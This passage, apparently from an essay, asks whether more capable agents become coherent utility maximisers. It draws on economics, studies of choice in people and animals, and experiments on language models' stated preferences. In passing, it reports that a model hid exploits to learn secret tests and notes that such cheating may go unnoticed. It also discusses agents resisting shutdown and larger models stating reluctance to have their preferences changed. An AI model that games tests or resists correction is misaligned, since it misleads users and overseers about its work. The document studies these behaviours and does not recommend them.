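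It also does not imply that the agent has one fixed utility function, because the goals come from outside. Suppose a delivery robot is told to take a parcel from the office to the warehouse on Monday and to bring it back on Tuesday, and it does both. For each instruction, it acts as a maximiser whose utility is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, but no single ranking of the two locations fits both days.

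Someone could restore a single utility function by describing both outcomes as "the robot did what its instructions said". It is easier to tell whether the robot has that goal if it can influence its instructions. A robot that wanted as many successful deliveries as possible would have a reason to persuade customers to ask for short trips, or to issue instructions itself, while one that only responds to instructions would not. Richens and colleagues don't address this case, because their agents can't choose their own goals.

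More capable agents must know more about the world, but they needn't acquire a lasting goal. An agent without a goal of its own can still be dangerous. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it may have a reason to resist being switched off before it finishes its task. A user could also give it a goal with no natural end. And if its model of the world is good enough to carry out any instruction, it could use that model equally well to pursue a goal it had picked up in training.

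### Tools, agents and services

Developers decide what to train partly according to what customers will buy. In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argued that demand would push them towards agents. A tool gives information or advice and leaves the action to people. A share-trading program that has to wait for a person to approve each trade will lose to one that trades by itself, and the person's time also costs money. Gwern also argued that agents learn better than tools, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. If he is right, even developers who only want a more intelligent system have a reason to build an agent.

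In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed using many separate AI services instead of one general agent. Customers want particular results, such as a translation or a chip design, within limits on time and cost. Drexler argued that separate services could provide these results, and that some could develop new services. Together they could do everything a general agent could, he argued, without any of them pursuing a long-term goal of its own. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this approach might also reduce the chance of learned optimisers, because each service would face fewer kinds of situation.

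The way developers build the systems of 2025 and 2026 fits Gwern's argument better than Drexler's. Companies train general models by reinforcement learning, including on coding tasks where the model edits files and runs tests. The same model may also translate documents and answer questions about law. Drexler's picture is a better fit for how people use these systems, since a user typically gives a system a particular task and it stops when the task is done. Gwern's reasons explain why people would leave decisions to a system during a task, but not why they would want it to have goals that outlast the task.

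Grace points out that customers also have reasons to avoid maximisers. If users can't specify everything they care about, a system that maximises what they did specify may have harmful side effects. Employers often prefer workers who predictably follow the rules to those who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. The most profitable system may therefore be far from a maximiser, although Grace expects it to be more agentic than is best for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer.

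METR, which evaluates AI models, recently found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests, according to Højmark and colleagues. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for any public model with that test set-up. Customers who pay for working software might be cautious about such models, because they gain nothing from a model's ability to pass tests by cheating. But they may keep buying if the cheating is hard to notice.

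### How strong would competition have to be?

Economists have long debated a similar claim about firms. In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that firms behave as if they maximise profits, regardless of how their managers make decisions, because firms that don't will tend to go out of business. The same reasoning could apply to AI systems if incoherent ones lose money or customers.

This kind of selection takes time. Suppose 1 per cent of AI systems are maximisers, and the ratio of maximisers to other systems grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation. Maximisers then make up half of all systems after ln 99 / ln(1 + s) generations.

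| Advantage per generation | Generations until half are maximisers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 462 |
| 10% | 48 |
| 50% | 11 |

A 1 per cent advantage would take more than four and a half centuries to have this effect at one generation a year, but just under nine years if AI systems copied themselves every week. Grace argues more generally that pressure towards maximising has finite strength, so how far it moves a system in a given time is an empirical question.

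The calculation assumes that maximisers have a steady advantage and pass on what makes them maximisers, but neither is certain. Incoherent preferences do an agent no harm if nobody exploits them, and a maximiser may need more computing power or cause accidents that lead its owner to withdraw it. Developers also copy methods that improve test scores or sales, so a flaw that affects neither could persist through many generations of models.

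Competition between firms also selects for profitable firms, whatever kinds of AI system they use. A company could maximise its profits using only narrow tools and human managers. Bales's example of boards that decide by majority vote suggests that even the firm as a whole can survive with cyclic preferences.

Selection would be stronger among AI systems that trade directly with one another. A system that lost a penny on each cycle of trades would lose £100 an hour if it ran 10,000 cycles an hour. Its owner would soon notice and fix the fault, or run out of money. But the owner would only need to fix the system's preferences about the goods it trades, so the rest of its behaviour could remain incoherent.

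## Are more able people and animals closer to maximisers?

We can test the attractor claim without AI by looking at people and animals. They differ widely in ability, and evolution and experience have had a long time to shape their choices. If agents move towards maximising expected utility as they become more capable, more able people should make contradictory choices less often, and something similar might hold across species.

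### Two shops and a contradiction

Economists use revealed preference to look for contradictions in people's choices. This method infers what people prefer from what they choose when they could have had something else. The following example adapts one from *GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001). A girl has £8 to spend in each of two shops, and she always prefers more juice and crisps to less.

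| Shop | Price of a juice | Price of a bag of crisps | What she buys for £8 | Cost here of what she buys in the other shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | £2 | £1 | 3 juices, 2 bags | £7 |
| Second | £1 | £2 | 2 juices, 3 bags | £7 |

In the first shop, she could have bought two juices and three bags and had £1 left for a fourth bag. She turned that down, so she must prefer three juices and two bags to two juices and three bags. In the second shop, she could have bought three juices and two bags and had £1 left for a fourth juice, so she must have the opposite preference too. No utility function that rises with both juice and crisps fits both purchases.

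Her choices violate the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), which also forbids longer cycles through several baskets. Sidney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function of this kind fits them all. Choices can fail the test because it fixes the outcomes in advance, counting only the contents of the basket.

Afriat also devised an index of how serious the contradictions are. A researcher calculates it by shrinking every budget by the same fraction until the contradictions disappear. The girl's contradiction disappears once her budgets fall below £7, so she scores 7/8, or 0.875. Perfectly consistent choices score 1.

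### Consistency and ability in people

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave a test of this kind to 1,182 Dutch adults over the internet. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts, and the exchange rate between the accounts changed from round to round. They then received €0.25 for each point in one randomly chosen account from one randomly chosen round. The average score was 0.881, so the average participant was about as inconsistent as the girl in the shops.

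People with high incomes scored 0.033 higher on consistency than people with low incomes, and people with more education scored 0.026 higher than those with less. The young scored 0.051 higher than the old. Choi and colleagues also had results for 467 participants from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. These results had a correlation of 0.19 with consistency, so they account for about 4 per cent of its variation.

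Consistency on this small task seems to reflect something that matters outside it. Among households with similar incomes and education, a consistency score one standard deviation higher for the person who managed the finances was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth. But the study can't rule out that managing more money teaches people to choose consistently.

It is also unclear whether consistency is a general trait. In a separate experiment on risk, other researchers estimated how often people choose at random instead of following their preferences. Among the 624 people who took part in both experiments, the two measures had a correlation of only 0.18. Differences in method would lower the correlation, but the result gives little support to the idea that some people are coherent in everything they do.

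The effect of ability looks larger in Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009), *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, a study of 1,066 trainee lorry drivers at an American company. The drivers chose repeatedly between the same lottery and a certain payment that rose with each question. A driver who has switched to the payment has no good reason to switch back as it rises, so switching back is inconsistent. Drivers in the top quarter on a non-verbal IQ test were about 25 per cent more likely to be consistent than those in the bottom quarter, and about 15 per cent more likely when choosing between money sooner and more money later. Both results held after Burks and colleagues allowed for age, race, schooling, income and personality.

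Burks and colleagues suggest that people make errors in judging the value of complicated options, and that more able people make smaller ones. If so, at least part of their extra consistency comes from understanding the questions better, and their preferences may be no more orderly than other people's.

### Children and students

Harbaugh and colleagues studied how early in life people's choices become consistent. They asked children and students to choose a basket of juice and crisps from each of 11 menus, then gave each participant one of the baskets they had chosen. The table shows how many of a participant's 11 choices contradicted at least one other choice. The last row shows the number expected from random choices, if each basket were as likely to be picked as it was among the participants overall.

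| Group | Number of people | Average number of contradictory choices | Share with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second grade, about 7 years old | 31 | 4.3 | 26% |
| Sixth grade, about 11 | 42 | 2.1 | 62% |
| Undergraduates, about 21 | 55 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Random choices | – | 8.3 | 2% |

Consistency improved a great deal between ages 7 and 11 but hardly at all after that, although undergraduates are better than 11-year-olds at most intellectual tasks. Among 37 of the sixth graders, those with higher mathematics scores contradicted themselves slightly less, but the link was too weak to distinguish from chance.

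A later study with a harder task found that the improvement continues. Bruyneel, Cherchye and colleagues (2012), in *Are the smart kids more rational?*, asked 100 children aged 5 to 12 to choose nine times among bundles of grapes, mandarins and biscuits. The share who never contradicted themselves was 31 per cent in kindergarten, 48 per cent in third grade and 53 per cent in sixth grade. In a similar experiment with undergraduates it was 92 per cent, while random choices would be consistent about 13 per cent of the time. Older children also have more practice at choosing, so the difference between age groups isn't due to ability alone.

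Within age groups, the results are less clear. Teachers gave consistent and inconsistent children similar ratings in mathematics and language. When Bruyneel and colleagues compared children with the same language rating, those who were better at mathematics were more consistent, though this result fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among children with the same mathematics rating, those who were better at language were less consistent. Nobody predicted the language result, and the analysis included only 92 children, so it needs to be replicated before it can support a theory.

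### Passing the test without maximising expected utility

Someone can score perfectly on GARP without being an expected utility maximiser. In the Dutch experiment, a participant who put every point into the same account in all 25 rounds would score 1. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay out, so whenever the other account was cheaper, this participant could have had the same chance of a larger payout by choosing it instead.

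Choi and colleagues looked for mistakes of this kind by adding a mirror image of each person's choices, with the two accounts swapped. The swap shouldn't matter to someone who cares only about the money, because both accounts were equally likely to pay out. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Some of the fall is automatic, because doubling the choices creates more chances for a contradiction, but much of it probably comes from people favouring one account for no good reason.

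Expertise can lead people to choose consistently at the expense of what they want. Before testing undergraduates, Harbaugh and colleagues tried their snack experiment on economics lecturers and graduate students. Most picked all juice or all crisps because they knew this would guarantee that they passed the consistency test. They said afterwards that avoiding an embarrassing contradiction had mattered more than getting the snacks they preferred. Rewarding an AI system for passing coherence tests might similarly make its choices consistent at the expense of its preferences.

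### Errors that ability doesn't remove

If more able people are closer to maximising expected utility, they should be less prone to the classic errors of judgement. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many of these errors were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. They include framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same outcome is described as a gain or as a loss, and the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with a bad project because they have already paid for it. They also include the certainty effect, in which people give extra weight to a guaranteed prize. This effect explains the Allais choices and violates the independence axiom.

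Other errors do become rarer as ability rises. Stanovich and West mention one, probability matching. Suppose a light is red 70 per cent of the time and green otherwise, at random. Someone who matches this probability by guessing red 70 per cent of the time will be right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of cases, while someone who always guesses red will be right in 70 per cent.

The design of the studies helps explain the difference. According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, an article from Stanovich's research group, many classic biases are largely independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of a problem. In such a study, the contradiction exists only between groups, so even a very clever participant has no contradiction of their own to notice and correct. In the light experiment, by contrast, a participant can work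 out the better strategy from what is in front of them. This fits the condition in AI Impacts' analysis that an agent has to detect a flaw before it can remove it.

The participants were also university students, whose abilities vary less than those of the general population, which makes any correlation harder to see. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne and colleagues, 2021) cites several studies in which measures of rationality correlate positively with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Since tests of rationality usually pose unfamiliar problems, they may partly measure fluid intelligence. The evidence suggests that ability helps people avoid errors they can spot, but helps much less with influences they don't know are affecting them.

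### Flies, rats and bees

Even fruit flies can choose mates consistently, which suggests that capability isn't the main thing that makes choices consistent. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) let male flies choose between females from different inbred lines. The males' preferences formed a single ranking without cycles, and following it gave them more offspring. The ranking stayed largely the same when the researchers impaired the flies' sight or chemical senses.

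Most rats and pigeons pass a simpler test than GARP, though a person could pass it and still fail GARP. In experiments that Harbaugh and colleagues summarise, animals pressed levers for food. Researchers increased the number of presses needed for one food and gave each animal enough extra presses to get its old diet. An animal with stable preferences should then eat less of that food, and 87 per cent of rats and 81 per cent of pigeons did.

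Honeybees sometimes do worse. Sharoni Shafir reported in 1994 that some bees chose in cycles between artificial flowers that differed in depth and nectar volume. A bee could get into such a cycle as the cable-buying program did, by ignoring small differences that add up over several comparisons. *Getting to the start line*, a review of how bees find flowers, notes that adding a third option can also change which of two options an animal prefers.

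These results don't show that flies are more coherent than people. A fly choosing a mate may need to compare only a few cues, while a person choosing a flat weighs rent, noise, neighbours and the journey to work, and so has many more ways to be inconsistent. A fair comparison would give flies, rats and people the same choices, and no study here does.

### When natural selection favours a cycle

An animal can also break the rules of consistent choice because doing so benefits it. A small bird might need 10 units of food to survive the night and have one meal left. If it has eaten nothing, it should prefer a 50 per cent chance of 12 units to a certain 6, because 6 isn't enough. If it has already eaten 5 units, it should take the certain 6. An experimenter who didn't know how hungry the bird was would see its preference reverse for no apparent reason.

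Experiments can create such differences by accident. Experimenters can tell people what the options are, but animals have to learn about them through training, as *Are Animals As Irrational As Humans?* (2004) points out. If the training involves eating, animals trained with richer options may be less hungry when tested. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) argue in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* that these differences in state can be mistaken for irrationality.

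The biologists Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and colleagues extended the argument in papers from 2007 and 2014. They showed that natural selection can favour choices that form a cycle, because the best choice depends on what the animal can expect to happen next, and the available options may indicate what that is. Suppose a bird eats three kinds of food. A provides 12 units of energy and takes 10 minutes to eat, B provides 9 and takes 6, and C provides 5 and takes 2. The bird can't look for other food while it eats, so the net gain from a meal is its energy minus the energy the bird could have got elsewhere in that time. The bird has learned that A and C appear together only where food is plentiful.

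| Foods on offer | Energy available elsewhere, per minute | Net gain from each | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 units | A 7, B 6 | A |
| B and C | 0.5 units | B 6, C 4 | B |
| A and C | 1.2 units | A 0, C 2.6 | C |

The bird chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. In the wild, each choice gives it as much energy as possible over the day. But if an experimenter offered it the same pairs in a laboratory, it would look easy to exploit with a money pump.

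An experiment with starlings found a preference that seems harmful but has a good explanation. In *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015), starlings chose between options that might or might not lead to food after a delay. They strongly preferred an option with a lower chance of food if they found out straight after choosing whether food was coming. They couldn't use the information, so the preference left them with less food.

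In the wild, such information is often useful. Suppose one kind of prey takes ten minutes to chase and the predator catches it half the time, so it makes three catches an hour. Another kind escapes 80 per cent of the time, but the predator can tell within a minute that it will escape and give up. An average chase lasts 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 minutes, so the predator makes more than four catches an hour. This explanation also predicts that information should be less appealing if it comes too late to save any time. When the starlings found out only just before the outcome, they no longer had a strong preference for the worse option.

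That prediction matters because without it, someone could explain any cycle by saying that a hidden state, such as the animal's hunger or expectations, must have changed, just as Shah constructs a utility function for a twitching robot. Researchers can test this explanation if they can measure or control the hidden state, for example by feeding all the animals equally and checking whether the cycle disappears.

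Evolution selects for the results of behaviour, so it doesn't have to produce animals whose preferences over particular foods or mates look consistent. It also doesn't always favour the choices that would be best for an animal living alone. *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* uses a model to suggest that risky preferences can become competitive as selection pressure increases, because an agent has to do better than its rivals.

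### Consistent choices and conflicting aims

The lorry drivers also played a game in pairs, which provides some evidence on whether more able people converge on a single goal. The first player could send the second $5, and the second could then send back up to $5. The experimenters doubled any money sent in either direction. A second player who wanted only to maximise their own winnings would send back nothing.

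Drivers with higher IQ scores sent back more than other drivers did after receiving $5, and less after receiving nothing. They also chose more consistently between lotteries and payments, but they seemed to care more than other drivers did about how their partner had treated them. Their behaviour may still be coherent, because a utility function can include a taste for returning favours. But an observer who knew only that the abler drivers were more consistent would have been wrong to expect them to pursue only money, the most obvious goal in the game.

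These experiments also leave out the conflicts that trouble able people most. Someone might never contradict herself over juice and crisps, yet spend years unable to decide between a career abroad and a life near her parents. The tests involve small rewards, and most compare choices people make in a single sitting. They support the idea that greater ability pushes people modestly towards consistency in choices where a contradiction is easy to notice and fix. A stronger test would follow people of differing ability for decades and check whether the more able ones abandon fewer of their plans or waste less effort on conflicting aims.

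## Do language models' stated preferences become more coherent with capability?

Researchers can ask a language model hundreds of thousands of questions, each in a fresh conversation with no memory of the others, whereas a child choosing between snacks gets bored after about a dozen choices. They can therefore look for contradictions across a much wider range of outcomes than they could with people, and put the same questions to models of very different ability.

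*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) concluded that models' preferences become more coherent as they become larger and more capable. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested a different kind of consistency and found no such trend with size. Both studies rely on what models say they prefer, which may not match what they do.

### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues compiled short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They tested 18 open models, which anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones. They say earlier budget experiments, from the era of GPT-3.5, had found that models chose rationally, but only in narrow tasks.

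The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so the researchers used about 9,000 and concentrated on those that looked like close calls. They asked about each pair ten times in each order. Models sometimes change their answers, so a fixed ranking can't account for every choice. The study therefore uses a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

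P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts the number in brackets into a probability. Suppose the average utility of a kayak is 1 higher than that of a coffee mug, and both variances are 1. The number in brackets is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the model should choose the kayak with a probability of about 0.76. If the averages differed by 3, the probability would be 0.98.

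Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent if they satisfy two of the four axioms, completeness and transitivity. To test for coherence, they fitted utilities to some of a model's choices and used those utilities to predict others. In a later version of the paper, they report that the utilities predicted 92 per cent of the held-back choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, compared with 50 per cent for a simulated model that answered at random. Across the models, prediction accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

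Cycles also became rarer. Random choices among three outcomes form a cycle 25 per cent of the time, but in the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent.

### Gambles, means and open questions

Mazeika and colleagues also offered the models gambles. Suppose a model's fitted utilities are −1 for receiving nothing and 1 for receiving $100. An expected utility maximiser would value an even chance of each at 0. If the model's choices imply a value of 0.4 instead, the error is 0.4. Models with higher MMLU scores tended to have smaller average errors, with a correlation of −0.87.

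The trend was weaker, with a correlation of −0.68, when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be the average of the utilities of particular Democrats winning, weighted by their chances. These correlations show that larger models come closer to expected utility, but not how close. The test infers its scale of utility from how often a model changes its answer, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derived theirs from choices between gambles. A perfect maximiser could therefore show an error if its answers varied for reasons other than closeness in utility.

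Mazeika and colleagues also tested for signs that models value some outcomes as means to others. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two possible endings. Suppose working hard leads to promotion 70 per cent of the time, and coasting 20 per cent of the time. If promotion has a utility of 1 and no promotion has a utility of 0, working hard should have a utility of 0.7 and coasting 0.2. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better. The fit was much worse with unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely, so a good fit isn't automatic. But a model that had only learned that people speak well of both hard work and promotion might fit fairly well too.

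Finally, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. For the largest models, it was more than 60 per cent of the time. The score counts all misses equally, whether the model's choice had almost the highest utility or a much lower one.

### Choices over time

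One result fits badly with the picture of models approaching a consistent maximiser. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 immediately or a different sum after a delay of between 1 and 60 months, and worked out how quickly money lost value with delay. With exponential discounting, a sum loses the same percentage of its value for every month of delay. With hyperbolic discounting, its value is

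amount / (1 + k × months of delay)

where k sets how steep the discounting is. As models became more capable, the hyperbolic formula fitted their choices better and the exponential one fitted worse.

Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent reverse its preferences as time passes. Suppose the discount parameter k is 0.1, and the agent can have $1,000 on a certain date or $1,500 six months later.

| When the agent compares them | Value of $1,000 | Value of $1,500 | Choice |
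|---|---|---|---|
| A year before the date | $455 | $536 | $1,500 |
| On the date | $1,000 | $938 | $1,000 |

A year ahead, the agent would pay a dollar to switch from the smaller sum to the larger one. On the date, it would pay another dollar to switch back. An exponential discounter wouldn't do this, because the ratio between the two values never changes.

Mazeika and colleagues instead emphasise that a hyperbolic curve leaves considerable weight on the distant future. They also note that people tend to discount in the same way, so models may have learned this from human writing. The experiment didn't show any model reversing its preference, because one option was always money now. Reversals follow only if a model applies the same curve afresh at each date. Even so, the result is a warning that models can become more consistent within one kind of question while moving towards a pattern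 that tends to produce inconsistency in another.

### Seven versions of the same outcome

Ajayi and colleagues started from the idea that if a model prefers A to B, it should normally still prefer A after A is improved. They took outcomes from Mazeika's set and varied one feature of each in seven steps, which they call a ladder, with the original always as the fourth step. For a statement about a recession, the steps might run from very severe to very mild.

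Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote the variations, and people revised the faulty ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked whether the order of the steps was clear. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed all the checks.

The researchers compared every step of the ladder with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times each. This gave 3,000 curves for a typical configuration, each showing how often the model chose each of the seven versions over one comparison statement. The researchers call a curve strictly monotonic if it never falls from one step to the next. A curve with win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 passes, but it would fail if the fifth rate were 0.48, below the fourth.

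Across 16 configurations, each a model with reasoning on or off, an average of 59.5 per cent of curves passed. The lowest score was 10.1 per cent, for a version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text, and the highest was 80.1 per cent, for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Six models were tested both with and without reasoning. The table also shows the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend, which a curve can have despite a few dips.

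| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Upward trend, reasoning off | Upward trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

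In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model did best whether or not it could reason first. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0 per cent, slightly ahead of the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model more consistent. They have only three sizes from one family to compare, which is enough to show that consistency needn't rise with size, but not whether it usually does.

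Reasoning raised the score of five of the six models. If capability means performance on tests, letting a model reason usually makes it more capable, so the gain is some support for the claim that capability brings consistency, though Ajayi and colleagues present it as a benefit that scale doesn't bring. But the share of curves with an upward trend fell in all six models, and some curves may have passed because they became flat, which weakens this support.

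### Why the two studies disagree

The Thurstonian fit gives every outcome its own average and variance, so 500 outcomes need 1,000 numbers. It then has to predict choices between new pairings of the same 500 outcomes. If it succeeds, the language model ranks those outcomes consistently, but the fitted utility function can still fail to extend to variations on them, such as a slightly better kayak. The ladders test whether it extends to such variations.

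More than a third of the curves contain a dip, yet fewer than 1 per cent of triples form cycles. This is still puzzling, because a dip in a ladder usually implies a cycle in which the model prefers the improved A to A, A to B, and B to the improved A.

The answer probably depends on how close the options are in utility. Suppose three outcomes have evenly spaced utilities, each with a variance of 1, and a model compares each pair once.

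| Gap between neighbouring outcomes | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 0.03% |

Cycles are common among outcomes of similar value and very rare among outcomes whose values are far apart. In Mazeika's study, GPT-4o gave its favoured answer 90 per cent of the time on average, so most of its choices weren't close. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are close by design, so the same model could do well on Mazeika's test and badly on a ladder test.

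Strict monotonicity is also a demanding standard, because a curve fails if it dips even slightly at any of its six steps. If each step had an independent 8 per cent chance of a dip, about 61 per cent of curves would pass (0.92^6), which is close to the average that Ajayi and colleagues found. A model that fails on 40 per cent of curves may thus get more than nine steps in ten right. In the extreme case of GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, at least 61 per cent of curves had a significant upward trend and still failed.

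In other cases the standard is too easy to meet. If the comparison statement is about saving a child from a terminal illness, even the best kayak should lose every time, so the curve is flat at zero and passes. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how the model ranks kayaks. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best score, but its curves were notably flat, and at least 22 per cent of them passed without a significant upward trend. Its lead may partly reflect lopsided comparisons.

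When Ajayi and colleagues showed models two steps from the same ladder side by side, the models picked the better one 97 per cent of the time on average. This is good evidence against the suggestion that the models couldn't tell the steps apart. They can usually identify the better version, but their choices don't always reflect this when they compare each version with something else. People similarly avoid more errors when the contradiction is in front of them. If a model compares B with A in one conversation and with an improved A in another, neither conversation contains both answers, so the model can't detect a contradiction between them.

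The range of models matters too. Mazeika's set includes models with as few as half a billion weights, some of which may have misread many of the questions, so much of the improvement with size could come from better comprehension rather than steadier preferences. Most of Ajayi's models understand the questions well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the utility fitting with seven recent models on religions, animals, countries and policies, and predicted 94 per cent of the held-back choices on average. The averages for individual models ranged from 93 to 96 per cent, and Qwen3.5-9B did slightly better than the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2. These results suggest that consistency about a fixed list rises while models are learning to understand the questions, then levels off near the maximum score. With scores that high, the test can't show whether the underlying preferences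 are still becoming more orderly.

Consistency also varied by subject in Ajayi's study. With reasoning on, 89 per cent of curves about life and species passed, compared with 43 per cent of those about religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest this is because models reproduce disagreements in their training text. That is plausible, but the set contains only four ladders about life and species and one about religion, so a single odd ladder could account for much of the difference.

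### Option order and forced answers

When choosing between two labelled options, some models favour a particular letter. Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. They conclude that always answering "A" expresses indifference when the prompt doesn't allow "neither". Averaging over the two orders counts such answers as a 50–50 choice, and the fitted utilities then predict other choices much better.

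The prediction result supports the view that the habit marks a lack of preference, but that lack could be a preferential gap instead of indifference. To tell them apart, a tester could raise the $3,000 to $3,100. An indifferent model should now choose the money in both orders, while a model with a gap might still answer "A" both times. The three sums in the example don't settle which it is, and a format that forces an answer is poorly suited to finding gaps. The distinction matters because a gap violates completeness, and Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's decisiveness as a sign that its preferences are becoming complete.

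Forcing an answer can also exaggerate a slight leaning. In one of Mazeika's most widely discussed results, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the main findings about countries did not replicate when a model could also say that it was indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues argue that forced choices reveal a bias the model would deny if asked directly. Critics can say that the format creates the ranking. A model that ranks lives only when it is forced to has at least two patterns of choice, and there is no special reason to treat the forced one as its real preference.

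### Wording

A model that always chose whichever description came first alphabetically would have no cycles in its preferences, and a utility function would predict its choices perfectly. Changing how the questions are presented helps to rule out such rules. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels on the options and placed the questions within long software tasks. The resulting utilities correlated strongly with the originals in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. An alphabetical rule would rank the options differently after translation, so these models were responding largely to meaning.

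Khan and colleagues got a more worrying result with 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers of five leading models of the time by more than the typical difference between countries in the human surveys.

Both findings can be true. If reversing the scale made a model rate every item one point higher, its ranking of the items and the correlation would stay the same, but its opinions would seem to match those of a different country. The surveys also cover contested opinions, while many of Mazeika's pairs are easy to choose between, such as a kayak and an asteroid impact.

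Mazeika's test of framing was mild because it reworded only the question, for example by asking which option the model would select instead of which it preferred. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes the same outcomes in different ways, as psychologists do with people, to test whether models' choices between treatment programmes shift. A utility function over outcomes should assign them the same values however they are described, so stable answers here would be stronger evidence of one than stable answers to a rephrased question.

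Numerical valuations are harder to keep consistent than rankings. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had models estimate how much a person would pay for various items. To be consistent, someone who would pay £30 for a lamp and £50 for a chair should want £20 to accept the lamp in place of the chair. Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function faithfully summarises the models' answers. Because the models were estimating a person's preferences, the result leaves open how consistent they are about their own.

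### Whose preferences are they?

A model that passed every one of these tests would be an as-if maximiser, but only for that list of outcomes and that way of asking about them. Ajayi's results show that the match can break down with small changes to the outcomes.

The utility function that fits a model's choices may also belong to a character the model is playing. Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The same weights can therefore produce very different rankings depending on the prompt. Without such instructions, the ranking describes the model's default assistant. Mazeika and colleagues found that these default rankings became more alike as models became more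 capable, and suspect that overlapping training data is the reason. If so, part of the apparent growth in coherence could come from models getting better at summarising views that are common in that data.

For maximisation to be an attractor, models would also have to stay maximisers. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed, and larger models were less willing to accept reversals of their strong preferences. Stated reluctance didn't stop training from changing preferences, at least in a small model. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 choices by a simulated panel of citizens, its agreement with the panel on new questions rose from 73 to 91 per cent. The share of open questions on which it gave its highest-utility answer fell from 37 to 30 per cent, so the training changed the model's preferences more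 than how closely its answers followed them.

Future increases in consistency will be harder to interpret. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, point out that researchers now train models directly to behave the same way across prompts that differ only in irrelevant details. If a model trained this way has few preference cycles, the reason may be that its developers trained it to be consistent, so the result would be weak evidence that capability alone pushes models towards maximising utility.

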